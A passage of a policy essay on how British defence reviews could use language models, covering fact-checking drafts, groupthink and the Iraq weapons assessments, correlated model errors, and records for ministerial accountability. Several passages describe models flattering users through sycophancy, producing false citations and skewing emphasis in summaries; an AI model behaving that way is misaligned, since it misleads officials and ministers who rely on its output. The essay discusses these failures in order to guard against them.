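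The team should therefore also check every claim that would change a recommendation if it were wrong. In the mine warfare chapter, those claims would include the cost of a minehunter, the number of ships that use the strait and the report that crews have practised laying mines, but perhaps not the year the naval base opened. Officials should choose the claims themselves, because a model that gets the argument wrong may also be wrong about which facts the argument depends on.

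Links to sources make checking quicker, particularly if the model gives a page number and an exact quotation. Ordinary search software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the document. A person still has to read the surrounding text, because "exports fell sharply" may be an accurate quotation from a sentence about a different country. Links can also give false reassurance, because a page full of references looks as if somebody has checked it. The documents with false citations also contained many references.

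A second model can compare all 400 claims with their sources in minutes, without the fatigue that affects human checkers. DBT Assist includes a "Submissions Checker", which challenges the argument and evidence in a draft, according to Dennen and Chernbumroong. However, a second model may misread a source in the same way as the first, and people may check less once it has approved a draft. The planted errors can test the second model too. It is best to give it one claim and one source at a time, without the rest of the chapter, so that a persuasive argument cannot influence its answer.

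Having two people check separately helps if they miss different errors. Suppose a draft has 12 errors and each person catches 60% of them. If their misses are unrelated, only about two errors remain (12 × 0.4 × 0.4). If both miss the same ones, nearly five remain, as many as with one person. The overlap between their lists can help estimate how many errors remain. If one person finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 (8 × 6 ÷ 4). Together they have found ten, so about two are left. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

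The two people should work from separate copies of the draft, because a second reader who sees the first reader's marks will tend to look in the same places. One could start from the draft and trace each claim to its source. The other could start from the sources, write down what they show about the main questions, and only then read the draft. The second method takes longer, but it is the only one of these checks likely to reveal something the draft has left out.

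### When every fact is right

A chapter can mislead even when every claim in it is correct. Suppose the mine warfare chapter makes 40 correct claims. Thirty describe mines, the threat to the strait and the qualities of modern minehunters, while two describe sending ships another way. Only one source has reported crews practising with mines, and this appears in a footnote. An official who checks every claim will approve the chapter, but a minister who reads it will probably think that the threat is well established and that buying minehunters is the obvious response. Planting errors to test the checkers would not expose this problem, because it only measures how well people find false statements.

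There is some evidence that models distort emphasis in political material. Best AI Tools' *Brussels runs on summaries and AI is now writing them* describes a study that found AI summaries of European Parliament debates compressed, omitted or amplified some political positions relative to what members had said. A reader would need to know what was said in the debate to notice these changes.

People who oversee a model do not necessarily correct its slant. The EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that was not programmed to be fair as one that was. Hiring decisions are very different from defence chapters, but in both, each recommendation may look reasonable until somebody compares it with the others.

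To check emphasis, a team needs something to compare the draft with. An official who has read the evidence but not the draft can list the five most important points in order, and a colleague can then check where each one appears in the chapter and how much space it gets. If the second most important point is in a footnote, the team should either move it or be able to explain why it belongs there. The half-page that the drafting official wrote before opening the model can also be used for this comparison, although it will reflect that person's emphasis.

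The team can also look for the strongest fact against the chapter's recommendation. In this example, it is probably that there is only one source for the mine-laying. If a reader could finish the opening page without learning this, the chapter is misleading, even if the rest is accurate.

The person who wrote a response is often the best judge of whether a summary gets its emphasis right. Illingworth points out that asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview but never see the AI summary that the decision-maker reads. A review team could avoid this problem for its most important evidence by sending perhaps 30 respondents the summaries of their responses and asking what was missing. An engineer who had reported a radar fault would see at once if the summary mentioned only the budget. Respondents will want more space for their own views, so officials would have to decide which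 complaints were fair. The team could not send out summaries of secret material, so a colleague who knows the original would have to check those instead.

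## Preserving disagreement in the group

A chapter that has passed its checks still goes to the rest of the review team, then to other departments, and finally to ministers in the write-round. Each group is supposed to catch what the last one missed. This works only if people form their own view of the evidence and say so when it differs from everyone else's.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

In the early 1970s, the American psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain why able advisers had agreed to disastrous decisions. His cases included the failure to prepare Pearl Harbor for attack in 1941, President Truman's advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two decisions he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate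 cover-up to the failures.

Janis thought groupthink began in close-knit groups whose members valued belonging. He thought it was more likely if the group was isolated from outsiders, if its leader pushed a preferred answer, or if it had no methodical way of weighing options. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, notes that Janis later added three more causes: members with similar outlooks, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem.

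Members of such a group come to feel that they cannot fail and that they are morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options, ignores experts and makes no plan in case its choice fails.

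Janis's remedies were mostly about how to run meetings. The leader should hold back any preference at the start and ask every member to criticise. Separate groups should work on the same question, outside experts should attend, and someone should play devil's advocate against the favoured option. After reaching a decision, the group should meet once more to air any remaining doubts.

### What survived testing

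Researchers have tested little of groupthink theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and thought people had accepted the theory uncritically. According to Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables by 2011.

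The best historical test of Janis's groupthink theory was by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They took ten decisions and used historians' accounts to score how each group had behaved, then compared the scores with the pattern the theory predicts. Their results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. They also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. However, the historians knew how each decision had turned out, which may have influenced how they described the people who made it.

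The table combines Tetlock's results with the laboratory studies that Esser reviewed.

| Supposed cause | Laboratory studies | Tetlock's ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit group | Weak, mixed or no support in seven studies | Weak link |
| Leader who pushes an answer | Support in four studies, mixed results in one | Strong link for faults of structure and procedure combined |
| No methodical procedure | Some support in three studies, none in one | As above |
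| Isolation from outsiders | Mixed results in one study | As above |

Of the causes of groupthink that Janis proposed, the one he considered most important, a close-knit group, has the weakest support. A review team doesn't need to keep its members from becoming friends, and should worry more about a chair who announces a preferred answer early. In one experiment, groups with a directive leader discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's choice, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own group's choice.

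The evidence that groupthink leads to bad decisions is weaker than the evidence that it limits discussion. Turner and Pratkanis point out that directive leaders limited discussion in experiments, but few of the experiments found worse decisions. In a study of 19 international crises, American decisions made with more procedural faults had worse outcomes. However, one of the researchers was Janis, who proposed the groupthink theory, and harder crises could have led to both rushed procedures and bad outcomes.

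A model's summary that everyone reads before the first meeting could have a similar effect to a directive leader, because it presents one answer before anyone has spoken. None of these experiments tested a document in that role. Several of them gave each member some facts that the others lacked, and groups with forceful leaders brought fewer of those facts into the discussion. A shared summary may also leave officials with no such facts to contribute, unless each of them has read a different share of the original responses.

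### The Iraq weapons assessments

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, British intelligence judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors later found no significant stocks. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review of the intelligence in 2004. The much broader Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by Sir John Chilcot, also examined that intelligence. Chilcot had been a member of Butler's committee, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

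On paper, the British system for assessing intelligence had plenty of checks. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) validated its sources, a Cabinet Office team drafted each assessment, and specialists from several departments debated the draft. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the main departments, then agreed the text.

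The supposed mobile laboratories in Iraq show how a mistake reached a government dossier. From 2000, an informant described mobile facilities, on lorries and a train, that made biological weapons. SIS received his reports through a foreign intelligence service and had no direct access to him until well after the war. In September 2002 a second informant described mobile fermentation equipment but did not connect it with weapons. The dossier, published that month, stated that recent intelligence "confirms" that the Iraqi military had mobile facilities.

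Investigators found no evidence that the laboratories existed. SIS also learned that the reports contained a technical error. The first informant's account, if reported correctly, would have pointed to a liquid slurry unsuitable for stockpiling. The drafters, the specialists and the committee could all have done their jobs well and still missed this, because they worked from the same faulty reports.

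Shared assumptions made the problem worse. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence had underestimated how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon, and analysts did not want to repeat the mistake. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its response to Butler, quotes his warning that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", risked becoming the "prevailing wisdom". An estimate written as a deliberate worst case could lose that label in the next paper and then become the standard for judging whether Iraq was telling the truth.

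The JIC did better on nuclear weapons. Iraq was buying aluminium tubes that might have been for enriching uranium or for making rockets, and the JIC reported that it had no definitive intelligence that they were for a nuclear programme. Butler praised the nuclear assessments for considering alternatives and explaining where earlier judgments had been wrong, and found the chemical and biological assessments less complete in this respect. Nuclear programmes are also harder to disguise as civilian industry, so the JIC's method may not explain the whole difference.

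### Whether it was groupthink

The clearest finding of groupthink came from the US Senate intelligence committee, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes in *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. The committee concluded in July 2004 that American agencies had suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It called this "group think" and found that the agencies had not used their formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions.

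Butler was more cautious. He listed groupthink among the general risks of intelligence work and recommended structured challenge, but did not conclude that it had affected the Iraq assessments. He also found no evidence that the policy concerns of senior officials had skewed the JIC's judgments. Chilcot wrote of an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had kept chemical and biological capabilities. The Conversation's *How Tony Blair, Jack Straw and Lord Goldsmith come out of the Chilcot report* says his account seems to imply a form of groupthink.

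People can share a belief without groupthink, which in Janis's sense requires members of a group to suppress doubts to preserve their agreement. Other countries' intelligence services reached broadly the same conclusion about Iraq, and Hans Blix, the head of the United Nations weapons inspectors, privately did too. They did not all belong to one close-knit group, but they knew about the same history of Iraqi deception, and some relied on the same informants. The Institute for Government argues that the belief was understandable given Saddam's record, although it agrees that more challenge would have been better.

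The way ministers made decisions fits Janis's theory more closely. Cabinet committees exist partly to test policy options, but the Iraq Inquiry found that the committee on defence and overseas policy last met about Iraq in March 1999, four years before the invasion. Tony Blair settled most questions about Iraq with one or two ministers and a few officials. By contrast, ministers held 46 meetings on terrorism and Afghanistan between September 2001 and January 2002. Lord Turnbull, the Cabinet Secretary at the time, defended the small Iraq meetings as a professional forum that, with one possible exception, included the right people.

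The two problems need different remedies. A better chair may draw out doubts that people are hiding, but if everyone sincerely believes the same thing because they have relied on the same source, there may be no doubts to draw out, and somebody has to go back to the source. After Butler's review, the government set up a permanent team to challenge JIC assessments and told drafters to always re-examine past judgments.

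### Five teams and one model

A language model could become a common source for departments that otherwise work separately. The Foreign Office, the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence might each ask the same model whether an ally would keep its bases open in a war. If all three accept the same wrong answer, their agreement in the write-round will look like independent confirmation.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

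The cost of copying is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question. Five teams answer it, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least three are right is:

(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

When five teams work separately and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right more often than any single team, because the teams that are right often outvote those that are wrong. If all five copy a model that is also right 70% of the time, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

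| How the teams work | Majority is right | All five agree on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 0.2% |
| All copy the model on the same half of the questions | 77% | 15% |
| Each team copies on its own random half | 75% | 3% |
| All always copy the model | 70% | 30% |

Each team is right 70% of the time in every row, so checking the teams one by one would not reveal the problem. The last column shows the greater danger for a minister: when all five teams agree, they are right about 99% of the time if they work independently, but only 70% of the time if they copy. A minister who does not know about the copying will be equally reassured in both cases.

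If the model were right 90% of the time, teams that copied it would do better than the independent majority. Some models may already be that accurate on narrow factual questions. But the teams' agreement would add no evidence beyond the model's own answer, and nobody would be in a position to notice the 10% of answers that were wrong. The 84% figure for the independent majority is also probably too high, because real departments are never fully independent, as Iraq showed.

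Before counting agreement between departments as evidence, the review team can ask each one whether it used a model and what it gave the model to read. The team can then count shared output only once, as with the repeated reports of mine-laying. It is also worth having one team answer the most important questions without a model.

### Whether models narrow the range of ideas

The five-team example covers questions with two possible answers. Reviews also depend on people thinking of different options, and there is experimental evidence that models can make those options less varied.

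In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could see story ideas from GPT-4, and 600 other people rated the results. Writers who could see up to five ideas produced stories that raters found about 8% more novel, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer had a good reason to use the model, but the stories written with AI ideas were less varied as a group.

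*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) describes a task in which people invented a toy using a fan and a brick. Nine people who had used ChatGPT separately came up with the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Different models also produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models' answers to open-ended requests. In one example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. A team that asks three models for ways to protect a strait may get three versions of the same list.

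Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that seeing a high proportion of AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative. In their experiment, more than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, some of which the researchers had replaced with AI ideas. The results may differ because these people saw the AI's ideas as examples among others, whereas ChatGPT users can ask for a finished answer and adopt it.

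The wording of the prompt also affects how varied a model's ideas are. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch found that GPT-4's product ideas were less varied than those of groups of people. The gap nearly closed when the researchers told the model to work in steps, first listing ideas and then making them bolder and more different from one another.

Defence policy is very different from stories and toys, because cost and geography rule out many options and some convergence is a sign that people have understood the problem. Variety also has no value if the extra options are bad. A team can test how the model affects its own work by having officials list options separately, consult the model and then list them again. If six officials start with 14 different options between them and end with eight, the team should look at which options disappeared.

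### Devil's advocates, human and artificial

One way to restore disagreement is to assign someone to play devil's advocate, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as sincere disagreement. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. In a related study, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

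Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter takes a risk by speaking and may be impossible to persuade, so colleagues have to reconsider their own position. Everyone knows that a devil's advocate will stop when the exercise ends. The group can then feel that it has heard the other side without having taken it seriously.

Researchers have begun to use language models as devil's advocates. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups make decisions with recommendations from an AI system, while a language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. They found some evidence that groups relied on the AI system more appropriately when the language model challenged the system's recommendation. Participants preferred a devil's advocate that could reply to them, and it did not usually add much to their workload.

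A model told to object resembles Nemeth's devil's advocate more than her sincere dissenter. It has no reputation at stake, and the group knows that a different instruction would have made it argue the opposite. Because of sycophancy, it may also give way as soon as a senior official pushes back. It has some advantages over a human in the role, since it can draw on a wide range of material and will not soften an objection to protect a friendship. But the experiment did not compare it with a person who sincerely disagreed, so it is unclear how much these advantages matter.

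A review team may get more from a model by using it to find people who really disagree. Among 8,000 responses, several probably come from people who know the subject and think the team's favoured option is a mistake. A search tool can find these responses, and the chair can read out the best one verbatim or invite its author to a meeting. The objection then comes from someone who believes it and can answer questions.

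The case for using a model is stronger when junior staff are afraid to object. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. When a language model supplied counterarguments, participants found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied with both the discussion and its outcome. Junior members in the minority benefited most. However, greater satisfaction does not show that the groups made better decisions, and participants with temporary ranks did not face the risk that junior staff take when they contradict the people who write their appraisals.

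A junior official in a meeting can more easily bring up a concern, such as the cost of rerouting ships, if a language model has already listed it. But a chair who has already seen the objections in the model's output may feel less need to ask for anyone else's, and an official who doubts the model's summary may find it harder to speak if senior colleagues have praised it. The chair can reduce both problems by asking the most junior person to speak first and showing the model's objections last.

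Officials who are encouraged to disagree may also need access to the evidence. In September 2002 Dr Brian Jones, who led the defence intelligence branch for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, objected in writing that the Iraq dossier was too certain about chemical weapons. His managers replied that a new report, too secret for his team to see, had settled the matter. SIS withdrew that report in July 2003. In its response to the Butler Review, the UK Government accepted that managers should have arranged for the experts to see the intelligence instead of judging it themselves. An official who doubts a model's summary similarly needs access to the responses behind it, and somebody with the authority to hold up the draft while the official reads them.

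## Advising ministers and recording how the advice was made

A strategic review reaches the minister as a submission of a few pages that condenses months of reading and argument. The minister may read little else on the subject before deciding, and will then have to explain the decision to Parliament. If a language model sorted the evidence or drafted the text, somebody must also be able to explain what the model did.

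### The duties of officials and ministers

The Civil Service Code requires British officials to base their advice on evidence, present the facts and options accurately, and not ignore inconvenient facts. They must also correct errors quickly and keep accurate official records. These duties apply however an official produces the advice. An official who copies a false figure from a model has misinformed the minister, just as if they had misread a report. Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, must be honest but don't have to be impartial.

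Under the Ministerial Code, ministers must fairly consider officials' advice but may reject it. They answer to Parliament for what their departments do, and must correct any false statement they make there as soon as they can.

Decisions about money are recorded more clearly. The most senior official in a department is normally its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends public money. If a minister wants to do something that the accounting officer considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the accounting officer asks for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official must carry it out. The department normally publishes the exchange, so everyone can see that the minister took responsibility.

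An accounting officer might object to buying twelve new minehunters because a model's cost comparison showed another option to be better value. If nobody has redone the comparison, the minister and the accounting officer could end up publicly disputing a calculation that neither can explain.

Officials who give evidence to parliamentary committees follow Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, which Parliament has never formally accepted. They speak on behalf of their minister and do not normally reveal the advice they gave, though accounting officers also answer for their own responsibilities. The official who wrote the prompts may be the only person who knows how a model shaped the advice, and a committee would find it hard to question that official. It could question the minister, but the minister would know only what officials had passed on.

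New Zealand has similar duties but is more open about advice. Its Public Service Act 2020 makes "free and frank" advice to ministers a legal principle, and the government publishes many Cabinet papers within weeks of a decision. Officials there write much of their advice expecting the public to read it soon.

### Whether a signature is enough

Ministers often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a named person is still responsible, as Pollard did during the 2025 defence review.

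There is a good case that all that matters is that one person signs the advice and takes responsibility for it. Ministers sign many documents they did not write, and a submission on minehunters may contain work by economists, engineers and naval officers whom the minister will never meet. Because one person signs, Parliament does not have to find out who wrote each sentence. The signatory takes the blame if the advice is wrong and cannot shift it to software, so they have a strong reason to check the work first. It is hard to see why Parliament should care what produced the first draft if the advice is right. Special rules for AI might even weaken responsibility by encouraging departments to blame the model for mistakes.

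New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman takes much the same view of requests for official information. According to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman’s office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), ministers and agencies remain accountable for their decisions on these requests whatever technology they use. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence goes further by requiring staff to validate an AI tool's output and get a deputy secretary's approval before they use it in the ministry's work. That should discourage careless use, but a deputy secretary who approves twenty outputs a week may know little about any of them.

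Accountability also means being able to explain a decision. Suppose a committee asks why the government chose to buy ten minehunters instead of rerouting ships. The minister asks the permanent secretary, who asks the official who drafted the chapter. She remembers that the model's first draft had one paragraph on other routes and that nobody added to it. That explains how the text was written, but not why the government should buy minehunters. Asking the model would not help either, because it has no record of the original work and would write a plausible new justification. The minister can accept the blame for the decision but has no reasons to give the committee.

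Defenders of the signature can reply that ministers have always relied on work they did not see. The ministers who published the Iraq dossier had never met the informant who described mobile laboratories. People are also poor at reconstructing their own reasoning. An official who has since changed jobs may not remember why a draft left out an option, so a saved prompt and its output could be better evidence than anyone's memory.

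But the Iraq case also shows the value of a paper trail. Investigators could trace the claim about the laboratories from the dossier back through the intelligence assessments to the informant's reports, because people had written each document and could answer questions about it. Ministers not knowing the details is nothing new, but with a language model there can be a step in the work that nobody saw. If a model had merged the reports and nobody had kept its output, investigators might never have learned whether the informant or the software was at fault.

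A signature therefore establishes who is responsible for the advice, but only a record can show why it reached the conclusions it did. The Ministry of Defence has accepted a similar principle for intelligence. In June 2025 Pollard told MPs that assessments using AI must meet the same standards as any others, including "auditability", according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025). An auditor can check an assessment only if analysts have kept the material behind it.

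### What British departments have disclosed

The Ministry of Defence revealed little about the tool it used in its own review while that review was under way. Army Technology sent five questions under the Freedom of Information Act. The review's secretariat declined to answer three of them, about the tool's name, the company that owned it and the value of the contract. It cited exemptions for information due for later publication, for defence and for commercial interests, and argued that disclosure would probably harm strategy development and operational capability. The supplier later named itself.

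The team had some reason for secrecy while it was still processing responses, since an attacker who knows the model can practise on it. That argument is weaker for the value of the contract, and weaker still once the review was over. The National Archives, which keeps the government's historical records, also refuses to name its AI tools for cyber-security reasons. Yet the culture department has told Parliament that it uses a secure version of Google's Gemini. In an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, it also listed the tasks it gives to AI, including summarising emails, drafting reports and a trial on consultation responses. A defence review is a more attractive target than a culture department, but the Ministry of Defence could have published a similar list without naming a product.

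The ministry may not be able to list the tasks it used AI for across its policy work. As Thomas reported on 13 November 2026, it does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents. Individual officials may well keep their own records, such as prompts saved in a project folder. But if an MP asked how many chapters of the next review a model had drafted, the ministry would have to ask every author.

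Each of the Ministry of Defence's component organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). These officers make sure their organisations adopt AI in line with the ministry's policy. They could require teams to keep records, but appointing them does not create a record of what went into a particular submission.

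On the day of Thomas's report, a train passenger photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive" (Lloyd, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*, 2026). Downing Street replied that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft (New Vision, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work*, 2026). It added that the Prime Minister had used none of the suggestions, but did not say who wrote the draft (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

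Burnham gave the speech to a Labour Party conference in Cardiff, and a little more emotion in it would have been very unlikely to change government policy. But the case shows why an assurance needs a record to support it. To confirm that Burnham used none of the suggestions, an outsider would need the draft, the conversation with ChatGPT and the speech as he gave it. Even those records would not rule out influence, because the co-writing experiments found that a model can influence people who accept none of its suggestions.

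### Ministers who ask a chatbot themselves

Some ministers consult a chatbot without going through officials. The best-documented case is Peter Kyle, who was Britain's technology secretary when New Scientist asked for his ChatGPT records. The request was believed to be the first in the world to test whether freedom of information law covers chatbot conversations, according to Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*.

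Even when the law covers a minister's chatbot records, the cost of separating them from private conversations can prevent their release. In January 2025 somebody asked Kyle's department for his full ChatGPT history. DSIT's *Response* (2025) of 11 February explains that the department refused because the export mixed private and official conversations. Separating them would have cost more than £600, or 24 hours' work, the limit above which a central government department can refuse a request. The department suggested a narrower request for a plain text copy of the official conversations, which it released a month later.

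That copy, in DSIT's second *Response* (2025), has seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked about antimatter and quantum physics, and twice what "digital inclusion" means. Only one question was about policy. He asked why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT's answer accepted that they were slow, gave ten reasons without a source for any of them, and suggested remedies, including government grants.

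The release does not give the dates of the questions or the version of ChatGPT, and it cannot show what Kyle did with the answers. UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025) reports that his department defended his use of the tool and said it did not replace advice from officials. That may well be true of these seven questions, most of which he could have looked up in an encyclopedia.

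On 10 April 2025, DSIT gave two replies about its other ministers that appear to conflict. In another *Response* (2025), it said that it held AI conversations by four of them but that releasing these would be too burdensome. Its reasons referred to Kyle's ChatGPT history and an email with a specific subject line, neither of which was in the request, so officials may have reused text from another case. In a separate reply, DSIT said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. Both replies could be accurate if the four had used other AI tools, but a member of the public could not tell whether they had. The Scottish Government, relying entirely on its ministers' word, said that they do not use language models for government business.

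Ministers have long taken advice from friends, newspapers and lobbyists, and nothing in the Ministerial Code stops them from seeking other opinions. A chatbot has some advantages over these sources. A new defence secretary can ask it, without embarrassment, what a minehunter does. She can also ask for the best arguments against a submission before meeting the officials who wrote it, which may improve the discussion.

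The danger is greatest when the minister already has a preference. If she asks a chatbot why the navy needs more frigates, it will probably give her a persuasive case for them because of sycophancy. A submission from officials that recommends minehunters then looks timid to her. The officials do not know that she used a chatbot, so they cannot point out that its figures are old or that its answer leaves out a secret report.

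The Ministerial Code says that a minister who ends up discussing official business with an outsider when no official is present, such as at a party, should pass anything significant back to the department. A minister could do the same after a conversation with a chatbot by sending the saved text to her private office. Officials could then correct any mistakes in the submission. If she doesn't want them to see what she asked, she could at least tell them which argument she found convincing.

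### Current rules and an American proposal

In June 2026 the British government told Parliament that ministers, special advisers and officials may use only AI tools that their department has approved for official business (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, 2026). They may not use the public versions of ChatGPT and similar products without the department's specific approval. This rule protects secrets and makes it more likely that the department can find the conversations later. It doesn't address sycophancy, because an approved model can be as likely as any other to agree with its user.

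The AI Playbook, a cross-government guide, sets out general principles for using AI, including that people should keep meaningful control of it. The clearest guidance on records comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) says the law covers both the prompts that staff write for work and the model's replies. If a tool stores past conversations, the department must search it when somebody requests them. A department cannot withhold an output merely because it is wrong. Staff should move official material from the tool to the department's main records system and decide how long to keep it.

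A department could comply fully with the ICO's guidance and still be unable to explain its advice. The guidance applies to whatever the department holds, so if a tool deletes each conversation at the end of the day, there may be nothing to find. It also does not require anyone to record which conversation each paragraph of a submission came from.

Irish departments have tried to avoid the problem by banning staff from using AI to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists, though staff may use some AI tools for other work, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. British defence officials may use approved models when they develop replies to parliamentary questions. The Irish rule is simpler to state, but it would be hard to enforce without looking at what staff type, and it gives anyone who breaks it a reason to hide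 the fact.

An academic at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, published a more ambitious plan in June 2026. She argued that generative AI influences how analysts frame a problem well before they reach a conclusion, and that existing rules have no way to examine this influence. She proposed that intelligence agencies should:

- state which parts of an assessment came from AI and describe the prompts
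- require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured analytic techniques, so that people still do the thinking
- use several models alongside human judgment
- train analysts to recognise AI's errors and overconfidence
- keep audit logs, and investigate afterwards when AI has led to a wrong assessment.

She did not test any of these measures. The first would be difficult to apply literally. If a model turns an official's notes into a draft and the official then rewrites half of it, nobody can say which sentences are the official's. It is easier to record which tasks the model was given. Using several models is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because different models often make the same mistakes.

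The final proposal could be particularly useful in a strategic review. Barrons said that the reviews during his career had generally failed within two years. If a team kept its logs for that long, its successors could check what the model had contributed to each recommendation that went wrong. They should also check some recommendations that succeeded, or they may blame the failures on something the model did in both cases.

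### A record for one submission

A useful record can fit on one page if the prompts and outputs are in a folder that others can open. This example is for an invented submission on mine warfare.

| Entry | What officials might write |
|---|---|
| Tasks given to the model | Sorted 350 responses into themes. Suggested two of the five options. Edited the final text. An official wrote the first draft and set the figures. |
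| Model and version | Product, supplier and exact version, with the dates of use. The supplier changed the version on 3 March, after the sorting and before the editing. |
| Prompts kept | All prompts and outputs are in the project folder. No prompt mentioned the minister's preference. |
| Checks made | Two officials checked the 25 claims that the recommendation depends on and a random 60 of the others. They corrected three errors. Nobody read 270 of the 350 responses in full. |
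| Dissent noted | One official would send ships another way, because only one source reports that crews have practised laying mines. |

The entry on tasks is the most important, because a model that suggests options can influence a decision far more than one that corrects grammar. "We used AI to support drafting" could describe either use. The team should also mention any important task it chose not to give the model, as this example does with the figures.

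If a supplier later announces a fault, the department can use its record of the exact model version to find the affected submissions. Readers can also tell from the date of the change that one model sorted the responses and another edited the text.

Under "checks", officials should also record what they did not check, because a list of completed checks looks reassuring whatever its length. A minister who learns that nobody read 270 responses in full can ask whether that matters. The example would not meet this standard if it listed only the three corrected errors.

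The minister would need only two sentences in the submission, rather than the whole page: "A language model sorted the responses, suggested two of the options and edited this text. The report of mine-laying practice comes from a single source, and one official would prefer to reroute ships." The second sentence belongs there even if nobody has used a model, and keeping the record makes it harder to leave out.

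Before relying on the record, the team can give the page and the folder to an official who did not work on the submission. The official has an hour with them to explain why the recommendation is for minehunters and why the other options were rejected. If the official can't, the minister probably couldn't explain it to a committee either.

### Cost and candour

Filling in the page might take half an hour if the tool saves the conversations automatically. For a review with 62 recommendations, that comes to 31 hours, slightly less than it would take to check every claim in one long chapter. A review can easily spare that time. A department with 5,000 submissions a year would need 2,500 hours, about a year's work for one and a half people, and might not think it worthwhile. It could limit the full record to submissions that commit large sums or are hard to reverse, and ask for one sentence on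 the rest.

Searching the records later could take more work than making them. Both the ICO and New Zealand's Ombudsman report that people are using AI to write more and longer requests for information. New Zealand's central agencies, excluding police and defence, completed more than 87,000 requests in their last financial year. If a team tests a question with 90 answers, somebody may later have to read 27,000 words before release. In Kyle's case, most of the difficulty came from sorting official conversations from private ones afterwards. This suggests keeping the one-page record separate from the folder, so that the department can answer many requests with the page alone.

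The effect of recording prompts on officials' candour is harder to judge. Careful officials ask models awkward questions, such as "What is the most likely reason that the minister's plan will fail?" That prompt would look disloyal if a newspaper published it. Officials who fear this may ask blander questions, or ask the same question on a private phone. Using a private phone would be worse, because the record would then falsely show that nobody had used a model for the task, and readers would believe it.

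British law lets departments withhold material about the development of policy, or material whose release would inhibit frank advice, unless the public interest in releasing it outweighs the public interest in withholding it. Separate exemptions cover defence and national security. But an official writing a prompt cannot know how someone will weigh the public interest three years later. New Zealand's experience suggests that officials can keep giving frank advice even when much of it is published, although they may make their most awkward points in conversation rather than in writing.

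A department can make officials less tempted to hide their use of AI by including a record of how the advice was made in every submission, so that an entry about AI does not look like an admission of wrongdoing. Managers should also avoid treating a long list of AI-assisted tasks as a sign of laziness, or officials will shorten the list without changing how they work.

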